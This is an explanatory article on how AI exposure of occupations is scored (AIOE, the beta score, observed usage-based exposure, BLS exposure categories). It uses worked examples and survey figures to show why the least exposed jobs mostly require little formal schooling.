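# Education and AI exposure: why the least exposed jobs mostly require a high school diploma or less

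## What is AI exposure, and how is it scored and compared with education?

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence could perform or speed up the tasks of an occupation. Economists and computer scientists have estimated it for hundreds of occupations, mostly in the United States, and published scores that rank them. Budget analysts, who work with spreadsheets and written reports, score near the top, while roofers score near the bottom. Budget analysts usually need a bachelor's degree, and roofers usually need a high school diploma or less. On most indices, occupations that require more schooling also tend to have higher exposure scores across the labor market as a whole.

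A high exposure score can mean that AI would help a worker do a task, or that AI would do the task in the worker's place. Most scores don't separate the two, so exposure is not a forecast of job loss. A score's meaning also depends on how it was built. Education measures differ in meaning too, and people often confuse the schooling a job requires with the schooling its workers have.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

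Almost all of this research treats an occupation as a set of tasks. To score roofing, for example, researchers judge each of a roofer's tasks against what AI can do, then add up the judgments.

The lists come mostly from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. It has about 20,000 task statements covering more than 900 occupations, according to *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review of methods written for the O\*NET program. Of the review's 19 core studies, 16 used O\*NET data in some way.

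O\*NET gives many tasks an importance rating and labels them "core" or "supplemental". For roofers' helpers, for example, O\*NET OnLine's *Helpers--Roofers* lists checking that finished roofs are watertight as a core task with an importance of 84. O\*NET also rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension, finger dexterity and static strength. Each ability gets one rating for its importance in the job (1 to 5) and another for the level the job demands (0 to 7). An exposure score can be based on the tasks, which are specific to each occupation, or on the abilities, which are the same for all occupations.

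O\*NET is an American list. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that O\*NET staff have re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. They also warn that scores built on the list do not carry over neatly to countries where the same job title involves different tasks or schooling.

### The AIOE: starting from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built their index, the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), from abilities. They picked ten applications of AI in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had recorded progress since 2010. The ten are playing board games such as chess, playing video games, recognizing what is in pictures, answering questions about pictures, creating new pictures, understanding text, translating text,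 imitating the way people write, turning speech into text, and identifying instrumental music. They then surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about how each application relates to each of the 52 abilities, and used the answers to give each pair a relatedness score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten scores and can run from 0 to 10.

An occupation's score is an average of A over the 52 abilities, with more weight on the abilities that the job uses most:

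AIOE = Σ (A × I × L) ÷ Σ (I × L)

Here I is the importance of an ability in the occupation and L is its level. Each is divided by the maximum of its scale so that the two count equally.

In a simplified example with two abilities and invented numbers, written comprehension has an A of 6 and static strength an A of 2. In a desk job, static strength has a weight (I × L) of zero, so the score is 6. In a manual job, written comprehension has a weight of 0.15 and static strength a weight of 0.35, so the score is (6 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.35) ÷ 0.50, or 3.2. The manual job scores lower because reading makes up a smaller part of what it requires, even though the worker does read at work.

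The division at the end of the formula keeps an occupation from scoring high merely because it draws on many abilities. Felten and his coauthors give the example of surgeons and physicists, who had the third and fourth highest exposure of all occupations on the undivided sum. Surgeons need steady hands and stamina as well as reasoning, while physicists rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set of abilities. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons ranked 387th, almost exactly at the average.

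As a last step, the authors rescaled the scores of 774 occupations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A negative AIOE therefore means below-average exposure. The scores show how occupations rank and how far apart they are, but not what share of the work AI could do. Budget analysts rank fifth from the top, roofers 20th from the bottom and roofers' helpers ninth from the bottom.

Felten and colleagues checked the gig workers' ratings by keeping only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with computer science or engineering degrees, and the matrix of relatedness stayed much the same. Dropping some of the ten applications also changed little, because all ten relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities. This second check is a bit less reassuring than it sounds, because Felten and colleagues chose only software applications, to separate AI from robotics,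 so physical jobs were going to score low on any subset of the list. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) applied the same formula to 16 robot capabilities in *How exposed is work to robotics?* and found that exposure was highest in construction, farming, transportation and production.

### The beta score: starting from tasks

The most widely used score starts from the tasks themselves and takes large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained mainly on text, as its technology. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, worked through 19,265 O\*NET tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. Human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-4 each applied a rubric with these categories:

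- No exposure (E0): an LLM would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the result.
- Direct exposure (E1): an LLM in a chat window could cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Equal means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care.
- Exposure with extra software (E2): the LLM alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would. Image systems count here.

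The beta score counts the directly exposed tasks in full and the software-dependent ones at half, then divides by the total:

β = (E1 tasks + ½ × E2 tasks) ÷ all tasks

The half weight reflects the additional investment that the software needs. Alpha, the lower bound, counts only E1 tasks, while zeta, the upper bound, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. With human ratings, the average occupation has an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46. Slightly more than half of the average beta score therefore comes from E2 tasks, for which the raters had to imagine the software.

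The authors call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it because annotators could apply it easily. Under this threshold, a task that takes 40 percent less time with AI counts the same as one that takes just as long.

The ratings are also noisy for single tasks. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 66 percent of them under the beta weighting, with a correlation of 0.59, though they agreed much more closely once the authors averaged the task ratings by occupation. Some of the noise comes from work activities shared across occupations. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a gambling cage worker, who cashes checks across a counter, and to an online merchant, who needs only a computer. Annotators mostly did not know which occupation they were rating. The authors supplied the human labels themselves for activities that plainly required physical effort or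 dexterity. The human scores of manual jobs therefore depend on a few people's judgment, although other annotators would probably also have decided that a chatbot can't halve the time it takes to nail down flashing.

The scores are also dated, because the LLM in the rubric could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. Lund and colleagues call such scores signals rather than forecasts, and they cite a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and differed 3.6-fold in the average exposure they assigned. A beta score is therefore too imprecise to treat as an exact share of a job, but a gap as wide as the one between a roofer and a budget analyst is more reliable.

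### A roofer and a budget analyst

The table lists ten tasks each for roofers and budget analysts. The task statements are O\*NET's, with the longer ones shortened. The roofer tasks come from O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, the Labor Department career page *Roofers* on My Next Move, and College Board's *Roofers*. The analyst tasks come from O\*NET OnLine's *Budget Analysts*. The ratings are invented for illustration. A task gets 1 if an LLM alone could make it twice as fast, ½ if the LLM would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise.

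| Roofer | Rating | Budget analyst | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up scaffolding to provide safe access to roofs | 0 | Examine budget estimates for completeness, accuracy, and conformance with procedures | 1 |
| Cement or nail flashing strips of metal or shingle over joints | 0 | Review operating budgets to analyze trends affecting budget needs | 1 |
| Remove snow, water, or debris from roofs | 0 | Summarize budgets and submit recommendations | 1 |
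| Cover exposed nailheads with roofing cement or caulking | 0 | Analyze monthly department budgeting and accounting reports | 1 |
| Smooth rough spots to prepare surfaces for waterproofing | 0 | Perform cost-benefit analyses to compare operating programs | 1 |
| Install, repair, or replace single-ply roofing systems | 0 | Communicate financial reports and budgets to stakeholders | 1 |
| Install layers of vegetation-based green roofs | 0 | Compile and analyze accounting records and other data | ½ |
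| Waterproof or damp-proof walls, floors, roofs, foundations, or basements | 0 | Match appropriations for specific programs with appropriations for broader programs | ½ |
| Inspect problem roofs to determine the best repair procedures | 0 | Submit and monitor salary raises | ½ |
| Estimate materials and labor required to complete roofing jobs | ½ | Testify before examining and fund-granting authorities | 0 |

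The roofer's beta score is (0 + ½ × 1) ÷ 10, or 0.05. The analyst's is (6 + ½ × 3) ÷ 10, or 0.75.

Individual ratings are open to argument. Someone could reasonably rate the roof inspection a half because software could read drone photographs, which would raise the roofer's score to 0.10. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in many of their calculations. If estimating were the roofer's only supplemental task, its half point would be divided by a total weight of 19, and the score would drop to about 0.03. In both cases, the roofer's score stays far below the analyst's.

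Better models could raise these scores. If LLMs could handle the tasks that now need special software without it, every ½ in the table would become a 1, and beta would rise to equal zeta. The analyst's score would go from 0.75 to 0.90 and the roofer's from 0.05 to 0.10, so progress confined to software would widen the gap between them. To close it, AI would have to take on the tasks rated zero, which for the roofer are the nine out of ten that involve getting up on a building or handling materials.

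### Observed exposure: counting only what people use AI for

Beta estimates what could happen. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) presents a score that also draws on records of use from August and November 2025. The records come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The calculation takes several steps. A task can count only if its beta rating makes it feasible for an LLM. It must also turn up often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Use in which the AI carries out the task in full gets full weight, and use in which it assists a person gets half. The authors then average over the occupation's tasks according to the share of working time that each one takes. In simplified form:

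Observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × weight)

The weight is 1 for automated use, ½ for augmentative use, and 0 for tasks that are not feasible or appear too rarely in the records.

In the budget analyst example, each of the ten tasks takes a tenth of the week. Four of the six fully rated tasks appear in the usage records, two in automated use and two in augmentative use. (These figures are also invented.) Observed exposure is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + ½ + ½), or 0.30, compared with a beta of 0.75. If the two automated tasks took 40 percent of the week instead of 20, and the two augmentative tasks still took 20, the score would rise to 0.50. The roofer's one half-rated task probably falls below the usage threshold, which leaves a score of zero.

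Real occupations show the same drop. By the beta measure, LLMs could in theory speed up tasks making up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33 percent. Some of the difference comes from the models' limits and some from law, software requirements or the need for a human to check the result. For example, the beta raters marked authorizing drug refills as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that an LLM could speed up this task, but they had not seen Claude do it.

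About 30 percent of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. Zero means that the tasks appeared too rarely in the records to count, so some of these workers may still use AI. The records also come from one company, whose users write a lot of code, so a budget analyst's work with a rival product isn't counted. The authors had to make other choices as well, such as how much use is "significant" and how much more weight to give automated use. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend heavily on the weights, but it doesn't show whether Claude's users resemble other people who use AI at work.

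### Help, replacement and job loss

Neither the AIOE nor the beta score distinguishes automation, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, where AI helps a worker do it. Felten and his coauthors call their measure agnostic about the two, and Eloundou and her coauthors define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, whether AI augments labor or displaces it.

If a budget analyst's reports take half as long to write, the employer may want twice as many reports or decide it needs only half as many analysts. The job's beta score is 0.75 in either case. The outcome depends on factors the score doesn't measure, such as how much the employer values additional analysis and whether the remaining tasks still need a trained person.

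AI can also displace workers whose own occupations have little exposure. *AI and Jobs*, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, gives the hypothetical example of a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks. The firm fills the freed time with work that the low-skilled workers used to do, and lets one of them go, even though that person's occupation may have had hardly any exposure. The paper finds no sign of large job losses in its data, but the example shows that a low exposure score doesn't guarantee a secure job.

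Observed exposure partly separates the two because it counts automated use double, and it is presented as a measure of displacement risk. But it is only weakly linked to official job forecasts. An occupation's projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. The beta score alone shows no such correlation.

Past experience gives reason for caution about exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a prominent attempt to measure which American jobs could move abroad, which was also based on what was technically possible. It identified about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

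### Measuring education

Researchers commonly use four numerical measures of education to compare it with AI exposure. Three describe the job and one describes the worker.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for labor market data, assigns every occupation a typical level of education needed for entry. Its economists choose a single level based on the path most workers need to follow, according to BLS's *Education and training data*. For budget analysts, that level is a bachelor's degree. The method is clear and easy to use, but when an occupation has several entry paths, the category shows only the typical one.

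O\*NET instead surveys people about how much education a new hire needs. Respondents choose among 12 levels, from less than a high school diploma (1) to post-doctoral training (12). The levels in between include a high school diploma (2), some college courses (4), an associate's degree (5) and a bachelor's degree (6). Sartor and colleagues use the average answer as an occupation's required education, which captures some of the variety that the BLS category leaves out. My Next Move's *Budget Analysts* gives the usual requirement as "bachelor's degree or high school diploma/GED", so respondents evidently disagreed.

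The average can mislead, however. If half the respondents answered "high school diploma" and half "bachelor's degree", the mean would be 4, the code for some college courses, which none of them chose. The average also treats every step on the scale as equal, so going from a bachelor's degree to a post-baccalaureate certificate counts as much as finishing high school.

O\*NET's job zones are a coarser measure, with five groups that combine education with experience and on-the-job training.

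| Job zone | Examples | Usual schooling | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dishwashers, floor sanders | Diploma sometimes optional | Up to 3 months |
| 2 | Bank tellers, orderlies, customer service representatives | High school diploma | 3 to 12 months |
| 3 | Barbers, electricians | Vocational school, training on the job or associate's degree | 1 to 2 years |
| 4 | Cost estimators, graphic designers | Bachelor's degree in most cases | 2 to 4 years |
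| 5 | Lawyers, pharmacists | Master's degree or higher | Over 4 years |

Because the zones combine schooling and training, they cannot show which of the two is related to exposure. An electrician, for example, may have spent years learning the trade without attending college. For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues also looked at the BLS categories for education and on-the-job training separately.

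The fourth measure is educational attainment, the schooling that workers have completed. It comes from household surveys, chiefly the American Community Survey and the Current Population Survey. A worker's attainment can be higher or lower than the job requires. Many college graduates wait tables, and some people without a degree hold jobs that normally require one.

Such mismatches change the result. Suppose a town has 100 budget analysts, whose job requires a degree, and 100 roofers, whose job does not. Each analyst has an exposure of 0.75 and each roofer 0.05. If we group workers by the education their job requires, the gap in average exposure is 0.70. Now suppose that 20 of the roofers have degrees and 10 of the analysts do not. If we group workers by the education they have, average exposure is about 0.62 for graduates and 0.13 for everyone else. The gap is then roughly 0.50, though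 the jobs and their exposure are the same.

Sorting workers by attainment can also widen the gap. In another version of the same town, every analyst has a degree, no roofer does, and there are also 100 customer service representatives, whose job has an exposure of 0.70 and requires only a diploma. Sorting by required education puts all the representatives in the group without degrees, and the exposure gap between degree jobs and the rest is about 0.38. If 40 of the representatives are graduates, sorting by attainment moves them to the degree group and the gap grows to 0.44. Graduates in jobs that need no degree can therefore make the link between education and exposure look weaker or stronger, depending on whether they work in low-exposure jobs such as roofing or high-exposure jobs such as customer service.

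Researchers sometimes confuse the schooling a job requires with the schooling its workers have. Eloundou and her coauthors report that "individuals holding" bachelor's, master's and professional degrees are more exposed than those without formal credentials, but they measure education by the BLS entry requirement for each occupation. A barista with a history degree is therefore counted under the schooling required of baristas. Massenkoff and McCrory instead take the schooling of exposed and unexposed workers from the Current Population Survey, where the same barista counts as a graduate.

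## How strong is the link between education and exposure?

In 2022, half of American workers without a high school diploma had jobs in the group least exposed to AI, compared with 7 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree or more, according to Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023). The study is dated as a guide to what AI can do, but it covers almost the whole American workforce and groups people by the schooling they have. Newer measurements in the United States and Britain also show large gaps. But most workers with only a high school diploma are outside the least exposed group, and schooling beyond the bachelor's degree seems to add little exposure.

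### Who works in the most and least exposed jobs

Pew Research Center's analysts used their own judgment to rate the AI exposure of 41 work activities that O\*NET rates for every occupation, such as getting information or handling and moving objects. They rated 16 as highly exposed, 16 as moderately exposed and nine as hardly exposed, without considering robots. They put "Performing for or working directly with the public" in the high group because AI seemed able to do or help with most of the detailed tasks under it, such as answering customers' questions. They put coaching other people in the low group because it depends on personal contact.

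They then averaged O\*NET's importance ratings for each group of activities within each occupation. For mechanical drafters, who draw working diagrams of machinery, the averages are 3.28 for high-exposure activities, 2.88 for medium and 2.16 for low. These add up to 8.32, so the high-exposure share is 3.28 ÷ 8.32, or 0.39. The "most exposed" jobs are the quarter of occupations with the largest high-exposure shares, and the "least exposed" are the quarter with the largest low-exposure shares.

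The table shows where workers at different levels of education were employed. The 3 percent figure comes from Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's (2025) summary of the Pew results in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Worker's education | Least exposed jobs | Jobs in between | Most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 50% | 47% | 3% |
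| High school diploma only | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| All workers | 23% | 58% | 19% |

A worker with only a high school diploma was almost five times as likely as a college graduate to have one of the least exposed jobs. College graduates were a little more than twice as likely as diploma holders to have one of the most exposed. But two-thirds of college graduates were in neither group, so a degree is a better sign that a worker doesn't have one of the least exposed jobs than that the worker has one of the most exposed.

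These results depend on the judgment of a few analysts in 2023. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns instead used records of what people ask Claude to do. They matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks, gave more weight to frequent tasks, and linked the resulting scores to workers in the 2024 Current Population Survey. The education gap was wider than in the Pew study. The share of graduates in highly exposed jobs was 30 percent instead of 27, and workers with a high school diploma or some college were less exposed.

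Vehicles may be part of the reason. The Pew analysts expected AI to greatly affect the operation of vehicles and equipment, but Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no Claude conversations about it. Since few drivers and equipment operators need a degree, the Pew rating probably made the gap look smaller than it is for chatbots alone. The gap also appears among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian workers when each group is considered separately, so racial differences in schooling can't explain it.

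Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the schooling of the 30 percent of workers whose occupations have zero observed exposure with that of the quarter of workers whose occupations have the most. People with graduate degrees made up 4.5 percent of the unexposed group and 17.4 percent of the most exposed group. The worker data are from August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe who had these jobs before chatbots could have changed the workforce.

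The difference is almost fourfold, but only 17.4 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter had a graduate degree. Some of the others worked in occupations such as customer service and data entry that don't require college.

### Low exposure and little schooling

A rough calculation from the Pew figures gives some support to the claim that most people in the least exposed jobs have a high school diploma or less. It contradicts the reverse claim, that most people with a diploma or less are in the least exposed jobs.

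Of every 100 workers aged 25 or older in 2022, Pew Research Center counted 31 with a high school diploma or less and 44 with at least a bachelor's degree, which leaves 25 with some college or an associate's degree. Between a third and a half of the 31 were in the least exposed jobs. The number is probably near the lower end, about 11, because most of the 31 had finished high school. About three of the 44 graduates were in these jobs. Roughly 20 of the 100 workers had one of the least exposed jobs, so the other six must have had some college or an associate's degree.

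About 11 of the 20 workers in the least exposed jobs therefore had a diploma or less, a majority so narrow that slightly different rounding could erase it. It is much safer to conclude that most of them had no bachelor's degree, since about 17 of the 20 lacked one.

About 20 of the 31 workers with a high school diploma or less were outside the least exposed group. If we know only that someone stopped at a high school diploma, the best guess is that their job has medium exposure.

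The calculation uses the schooling that workers have rather than the schooling their jobs require. Some of the six people with a partial college education probably cooked or cleaned for a living, so counting by required education would probably increase the majority with a diploma or less.

### Comparing workers in the same occupation

Education could be linked to exposure because graduates work in more exposed occupations, or because they do more exposed tasks than others in the same occupation. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) separated these two explanations using data on 5,784 British workers from 2023 and 2024.

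The workers had rated how important each of up to 44 activities was in their own job. Solving problems involves different work in software development than in a skilled trade, so the researchers considered each activity separately for 25 broad occupational groups, which made 1,100 combinations. Nine LLMs then rated every combination: five versions of OpenAI's GPT, three of Google's Gemini and one Chinese model, GLM 5.2. Each model estimated how likely it was that generative AI could cut the time for the activity by at least a quarter, either alone or with additional tools. As in the beta score, exposure that needs extra tools counted half. A worker's score is the average across their activities, weighted by how important they rated each one.

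The nine models gave very different estimates of how much exposure there is. With the same tasks and instructions, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. Their rankings of jobs by exposure were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Each worker was therefore given a percentile rank, separately for each model, and the nine results were pooled.

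Graduates ranked 25.3 percentile points higher in AI exposure than workers whose highest qualification was secondary, and workers with less than a secondary qualification ranked 11.9 points lower than that same group. On a percentile scale, two workers picked at random are about 33 points apart on average, so a 25-point gap between whole groups is large. It was also larger than the other gaps in the study. Men and women had practically the same exposure, and workers in their thirties, forties and fifties were 7 to 8 points above those in their twenties.

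Henseke and colleagues then controlled for detailed occupation, comparing graduates only with non-graduates in the same line of work. The graduate gap shrank from 25.3 points to 2.7, so a graduate who works in a warehouse has nearly the same exposure as a non-graduate doing the same job. Education is linked to exposure almost entirely because it affects which occupation a person enters.

However, the method makes this result more likely. Two people in the same occupation get the same AI rating for each activity, so their scores can differ only if they give the activities different importance. The 44 activities also account for only about a third of working hours, so the index would miss any difference between the tasks graduates and their colleagues do in the remaining time.

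The nine models probably learned from much of the same writing about which jobs AI will affect, so they could also share a bias that averaging their answers wouldn't remove. The best evidence against a large shared bias comes from workers' reports of their own AI use. Henseke and colleagues estimated that in the first half of 2024, the probability of using AI software at work was 47 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs and 7 percent in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for education, age and sex.

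### Exposure by the schooling a job requires

If occupation accounts for most of the link, it makes sense to look at occupations directly. On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began classifying their AI exposure as low, moderate, high or very high. The classification combines five existing scores, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

Three of the scores are theoretical: the AIOE, the Eloundou scores, and a measure by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and a Microsoft measure that draws on conversations with its Copilot assistant, use records of what people do with AI.

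BLS ranked the occupations on each score and turned the ranks into percentiles. For every occupation, it took the median of the three theoretical percentiles and the median of the two from usage records. An algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians. For the 75 of 831 occupations that lacked at least one score, BLS estimated the missing values from the other scores and the occupation's broad field.

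According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the very high exposure category, including web developers and customer service representatives. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists housekeeping cleaners, firefighters and dental hygienists among its examples of low exposure. Cleaners need no formal credential, but firefighters usually need a certificate beyond high school, and dental hygienists need an associate's degree. None of the three jobs requires a bachelor's degree. Three examples are weak evidence, but they fit the Pew figures, which also make it safer to say that low-exposure jobs mostly don't require a bachelor's degree than that they mostly require a high school diploma or less.

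BLS gives several warnings about the categories. The categories are relative, so a job in the low category may still have a fair amount of exposure. They don't predict employment, wages or how widely employers will adopt AI. The theoretical scores assume AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023, three years before BLS published the categories, and the usage records may overrepresent early adopters. Most of the scores also cover only language, leaving out image and video generation.

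The five scores are also not fully independent, because three of them (Eloundou, Eisfeldt and Anthropic) depend on the same rubric. If that rubric is wrong about a type of work, the median of the five scores may be wrong too.

A simpler comparison splits occupations by whether they require a bachelor's degree. *The Degree Divide*, a chart from the college advice firm College Transitions, does this with exposure scores from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. The 253 occupations that require a bachelor's degree have an average score of +1.82, and the 491 that don't have an average of −0.91. The average across all 744 is about zero. The chart is not a research paper, and its group without a degree requirement mixes very different jobs, but the gap is in the same direction as in the worker surveys.

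The averages also don't show how much required education varies among the most exposed occupations. In the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026), the most exposed quarter includes occupations at every education level, including some that need a high school diploma or less. Documentation, data analysis and scheduling are among the most exposed of the 2,087 detailed work activities rated for exposure. An office job can consist largely of such activities whether or not it requires a degree.

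### Other countries

Much of this evidence depends on American descriptions of jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has an index that instead uses international task descriptions, task data from Poland, worker surveys and expert assessments. According to Nordqvist, the ILO estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3 percent were in the most exposed category.

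*The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of graduates in India, compared the ILO index with two American measures, one of them the AIOE. Across 130 groups of occupations, the rank correlation between the ILO index and each American measure was between 0.81 and 0.83. The correlation between the two American measures was higher, at 0.92. Occupations therefore rank in a similar order even without American task data, although with a correlation of about 0.8, particular jobs could still rank very differently.

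Countries with similar rankings of occupations by exposure can still differ in how exposure is spread across workers. In the Indian study's sample, about 18 percent of employed people (82,830 of 449,041) were graduates, compared with 44 percent of workers aged 25 or older in the Pew data. If graduates hold most of the exposed jobs in both countries, exposure in India would be concentrated in a much smaller share of the workforce.

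ISIS Malaysia (2025), a policy institute, estimated that 28 percent of Malaysia's labor force is highly exposed to generative AI. It also estimated that nearly half of all workers have jobs in which today's AI could substitute for at least 40 percent of the tasks, mostly structured work at a screen. It found that exposure stops rising, or even falls, at the highest levels of education.

### Beyond the bachelor's degree

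In most American measurements, exposure rises with education and then levels off. When occupations are grouped by job zone, the average beta score from human raters rises from 0.06 in zone 1 to 0.16 in zone 2, 0.26 in zone 3 and 0.47 in zone 4, where most jobs require a bachelor's degree. In zone 5, where a master's degree or more is usual, the average is 0.43, a small drop compared with the earlier rise.

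An older study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found a clearer peak in exposure among workers with bachelor's degrees. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019), these workers were more than five times as exposed as those with only a high school education, while workers with graduate or professional degrees were almost four times as exposed. The study predates chatbots, so the exact ratios matter less now than the finding that the most educated group was not the most exposed even then.

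In Britain the curve flattens even before the professions that normally require a degree. Henseke and colleagues grouped occupations by skill and calculated the average exposure percentile of the workers in each group:

| Occupational group | Average exposure percentile |
|---|---|
| Higher managers, professionals, technicians | 69 |
| Lower managers, associate professionals, clerical workers | 65 |
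| Skilled trades, personal services, sales | 29 |
| Operatives, elementary occupations, customer service | 14 |

Nearly all of the increase in exposure occurs by the second-highest group. The four-point difference between the top two groups is small enough that two of the nine AI models rank them in the opposite order. All nine rank both groups far above the trades and elementary occupations. The groups are based on skill rather than schooling, but they suggest that exposure differs most between office work and manual or personal service work.

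Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, however, found large differences in exposure across all their education categories, which suggests that exposure keeps rising with advanced degrees. Part of this may come from how they combined occupations. The Current Population Survey has a single category for college teachers, while O\*NET divides them into 37 occupations by subject. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns added up the Claude conversations for all 37, so this one category accounts for 20 percent of the total. College teachers usually have advanced degrees, so their very high combined score would raise the average for the most educated workers.

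The Anthropic comparison can't show whether exposure rises after the bachelor's degree or stays flat, because it compares only the two ends of the exposure scale. Graduate degrees could be four times as common at the top as at the bottom in either case.

An average for people with advanced degrees also combines very different kinds of work. Nearly all legal jobs are in the Upjohn Institute's most exposed quarter, while surgeons, who train longer than most lawyers, have an AIOE close to the average for all occupations.

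## Why do the least exposed jobs seldom require more than a high school diploma?

Neither the AIOE nor the beta score takes education as an input. Schooling and exposure go together because both depend on the tasks that make up a job, and the connection has four parts:

1. Employers ask for degrees mainly where the work consists of reading, writing, calculation and analysis.
2. LLMs are strongest at that kind of work, because they learned from text.
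3. People learn most manual jobs by doing them, so employers can hire workers with little formal schooling.
4. Manual tasks end with something moved, cut, cleaned or fastened, which an LLM can't do by producing text.

Few of the least exposed jobs require a bachelor's degree because most of them are physical, and physical jobs rarely require one. Physical work has low exposure because an LLM can't do tasks such as nailing down shingles. Desk work is less closely linked to degrees than physical work is to low exposure. Customer service representatives read and write all day but need only a high school diploma, and many other highly exposed jobs also have low entry requirements. Such jobs are much more common than mostly physical jobs that require a bachelor's degree. Some employers also ask for a degree because the law requires one, or because they take it as a sign that an applicant will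 be reliable.

### The abilities behind two jobs

O\*NET sorts its 52 abilities into four groups. The table gives examples of how a roofer and a budget analyst use each group.

| Ability group | Number of abilities | Roofer | Budget analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 21 | Estimating the materials for a job | Reading proposals, calculating, finding inconsistencies |
| Psychomotor | 10 | Nailing flashing, cutting shingles to fit | Typing |
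| Physical | 9 | Carrying bundles up a ladder, keeping balance on a slope | Very little |
| Sensory | 12 | Judging distances, spotting damage | Reading a screen, following a meeting |

Strength, balance and dexterity have low exposure on the AIOE, so they lower the roofer's average but barely count toward the analyst's. College courses in accounting or statistics build the abilities in the first row, while new roofers learn to work on a slope on the job, alongside experienced roofers.

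Job families show the same contrast. Sartor and colleagues averaged AIOE scores by job family, where zero is the average for all occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs average +1.45, legal jobs +1.39, and business and financial jobs +1.19. Construction and extraction jobs have the lowest average at −1.33, followed by building and grounds maintenance at −1.12 and farming, fishing and forestry at −0.96.

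Low-exposure work doesn't have to be dangerous or outdoors. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) scored 754 American occupations on 21 O\*NET ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion. Of these, 286 occupations with about 41 million jobs scored above the median for such conditions and at or below the median on both the beta score and the AIOE. Construction laborers are in this group mainly because of their surroundings, such as weather and dirt. Housekeeping cleaners are in it because their work is repetitive and leaves them few decisions, though they score below average for both hazards and unpleasant surroundings. The main thing the two jobs share is that both require someone to be there and handle things.

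### What experienced workers accept from AI

Ability scores are based on judgments about what AI could do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had AI models attempt tasks from nearly the whole American labor market and asked people with experience in each occupation to rate the results.

The researchers began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and had GPT-4 pick out those for which an LLM could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, which left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6 percent. GPT-5 then turned these tasks into short, concrete examples that contained all the necessary information and called for a written answer. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

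Each evaluator had worked in the occupation for at least six months and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, and 60 percent of the answers scored 7 or higher.

The acceptance rate was higher in construction (68.4 percent) than in computer and mathematical work (55.6 percent). This doesn't contradict the exposure scores, because the rate covers only the tasks that passed GPT-4's screen. Sartor and colleagues multiplied it by the share of each family's tasks that had passed, to estimate how much of all the work LLMs complete acceptably. The table's first figures for construction and computer work are these estimates divided by the acceptance rate.

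| Job family | Tasks an LLM can address | Answers accepted without edits | Tasks completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | about 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Computer and mathematical | about 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

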